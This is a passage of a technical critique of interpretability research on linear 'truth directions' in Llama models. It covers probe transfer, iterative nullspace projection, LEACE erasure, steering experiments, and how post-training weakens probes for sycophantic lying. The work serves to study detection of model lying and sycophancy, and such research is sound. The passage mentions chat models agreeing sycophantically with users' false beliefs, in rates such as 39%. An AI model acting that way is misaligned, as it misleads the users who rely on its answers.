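| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The 98% is therefore mostly a mathematical fact about good linear probes, and we learn little from it about truth in particular. Researchers still have to collect labels to use the weighted cosine, because it needs a probe trained on the target dataset. It is mainly useful for correcting claims based on the ordinary cosine, such as Azizian and colleagues' claim that truth directions for different tasks are nearly orthogonal.

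### One probe for every dataset

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on single datasets failed to find it. Their reasoning is sound but limited. A probe trained on one dataset can rely on anything that separates that dataset's two classes, so its failure elsewhere doesn't rule out a direction that would have worked everywhere.

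The existence of such a direction is a weak claim, however, because the joint probe could simply add up unrelated ones. Suppose each of ten datasets has its own truth direction, all ten are at right angles and equally strong, and the noise in every direction has variance 1. The sum of the ten directions keeps 1/√10 of each dataset's signal-to-noise ratio:

| Ratio for a dataset's own probe | AUROC of its own probe | AUROC of the sum |
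|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Above 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 8 | Above 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

If the individual signals are strong enough, the sum works almost perfectly even though the datasets have nothing in common. We can't tell from a near-perfect AUROC for the individual probes whether their ratios are closer to 4 or 12.

The joint probe may detect whether a reply does what the prompt asked for. It can't be detecting literal truth, because the honest replies in the expectation-inverted set are the false ones. A probe that succeeds both there and on ordinary statements must rank false statements higher under one prompt and true statements higher under the other. Jayabahu's joint training, by contrast, recovered the truth because the labels marked the true value in both kinds of conversation.

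A better test of a shared direction is to train a probe on all datasets except one and test it on the remaining one. A sum of unrelated directions would then score at chance. Azizian and colleagues ran this test on questions that models answered themselves, and the probes transferred poorly. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) provides more favourable evidence. Its probes scored near chance on some datasets after training on TruthfulQA alone, but Ying and colleagues report that training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer to other tasks.

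### Removing one direction after another

The erasure experiments were meant to provide more direct evidence. The first used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove information such as gender from word vectors. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on the label.
2. Remove every activation's component along the classifier's direction, as in directional ablation.
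3. Train a new classifier on the changed activations.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones because the changed activations no longer vary along those, so weight placed there would have no effect. In the original study, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so the method removes only the information that a linear classifier can use.

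Ying and colleagues applied this in stages, extracting five directions from all datasets together, then more from groups of similar datasets, and finally several from each dataset alone. The first general direction had accuracies from 0.85 on logical truth to 1.00 on insider trading, and the other four also worked across the datasets. The directions from single datasets mostly worked well on their own dataset and were near chance on the others.

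The number of directions found depends heavily on how the researcher fits the probes, so finding five general directions doesn't by itself answer the objection about sums. In the two-entry example from the start, the class means differ by (2, 1) and the variances are 1 and 4. Linear discriminant analysis finds the direction (2, 0.25). After the researcher removes it, the remaining direction still separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.60, although the concept shifts activations along only one line. Removing the difference of means, (2, 1), would leave nothing for a second probe to find.

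The same thing happens on real data. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing the difference-of-means direction a single time hid gender information from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. Five successive probes are therefore not evidence of five separate representations of truth, and each could still be a sum. The results for single datasets do suggest that some information is specific to each dataset, though it could concern wording as well as truth.

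### Erasing one kind of truth

The second experiment used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). It removes a concept in one pass while changing the activations as little as possible:

1. Subtract the mean activation, then rescale so that the activations vary equally in every direction. This step is called whitening.
2. In the whitened space, find each activation's component along the difference between the class means.
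3. Undo the whitening for that component and subtract the result from the original activation.

For a yes/no concept, the three steps reduce to

new x = x − δ · [w·(x − μ)] / (w·δ)

where μ is the overall mean, δ is the difference between the class means and w = C⁻¹δ. In the terms of the worked example, LEACE measures the concept with the filter w and removes it along the pattern δ. Both classes then have the same mean. *LEACE* proves that this is exactly the condition under which no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by any of the usual convex losses. AUROC is not such a loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance when their means are equal.

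Ying and colleagues erased one truth type at a time and trained new probes on the changed activations. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, while probes for the other types kept near-perfect scores on their own data. Transfer between the remaining types became uneven. Some probes still worked on certain types but failed completely on others.

If all the types shared exactly one direction, erasing it for one type would have erased it for all, so this result rules out the simplest form of a universal truth direction. The types' directions could still be close, though. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 8, two directions could have a cosine of 0.9 and a probe would still score 0.99 on one type after LEACE had erased the other. The selective failures of transfer are better evidence, because they show that what remains differs from type to type.

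To summarise these failures, Ying and colleagues fitted a model in which each group of datasets can share some directions. It assigned more capacity to directions shared by three to six datasets than to a single general direction or to directions specific to one dataset. The model assumes that a probe's AUROC above chance is the sum of contributions from shared directions. This is a rough approximation, because AUROC levels off near 1 and contributions with opposite signs can cancel. Still, the result favours partial sharing over a direction common to all the datasets.

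Neither erasure experiment shows whether the joint probe reads a shared direction or a sum of specific ones. The paper's discussion also leaves this open, suggesting that probes may find general directions as superpositions of specific ones.

### Steering along general and specific directions

For the steering experiment, Ying and colleagues used the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, for instance one person's name with another's, and measured

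difference = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They then added a multiple of a truth direction at layer 15 and measured how the difference changed. Directions specific to one dataset raised it by 0.05 on average, mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction lowered it by 0.07 because it made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

These effects are small. A change of 0.05 improves the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%, and a change of −0.07 worsens them by about 7%. On the questions where the model was most confident, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11. Steering made the model slightly more or less confident but rarely changed which answer it gave the higher probability. Comparing these changes with those from random vectors of the same length would help rule out a general effect of disturbing the activations.

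Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of questions favours directions from factual datasets. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general direction, which they think mixes information about facts with information about sycophancy. They also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones influence the output. But the specific directions in this experiment were constructed to be at right angles to the general one, so it can't be a sum of those directions.

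The fitting method may also matter. Marks and Tegmark usually got larger effects from adding differences of means than from adding logistic-regression directions. Steering along the difference of means averaged over all the datasets would test whether the general direction failed because it is general or because of how the researchers fitted it.

### Before and after training as an assistant

Post-training turns a base model into a chat model that follows instructions, often using human ratings of its answers. Ying and colleagues compared the two stages by training probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and testing them on sycophantic lying:

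| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Post-training cut the transferred signal, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, by about half in the 70B model (from 0.91 to 0.43) and by almost two thirds in the 8B model. The 0.62 is higher than the 0.55 in the transfer matrix, possibly because these probes had a stronger penalty on large weights. Probes also transferred better in two Qwen models before post-training, but only with the stronger penalty, so the size of the effect depends partly on the fitting method.

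Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of lying, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. This conclusion depends on the fall in the score reflecting a change in the activations, but they trained separate probes for the base and chat models, and Jayabahu found that retraining can create large differences by itself. When Jayabahu trained a new probe for each of 14 prompts given to the same Llama model, scores on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. Applying the base model's truth probe to the chat model's activations, and the reverse, would help show whether the fall comes from a change in the activations or from retraining the probe.

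The link to behaviour is weaker still. Pandey ranked attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words, by how strongly they respond to false statements and to users' false beliefs. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5% in Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model, but the number of heads near the top of both rankings fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Pandey also used training to reduce sycophancy in two smaller models by 93% and 46%, and probe transfer changed by less than 0.026. These probes detect whether the user is wrong, so the results don't contradict the comparison of base and chat models. But they show that the rate of sycophancy can change a lot while the overlap between two related representations barely changes.
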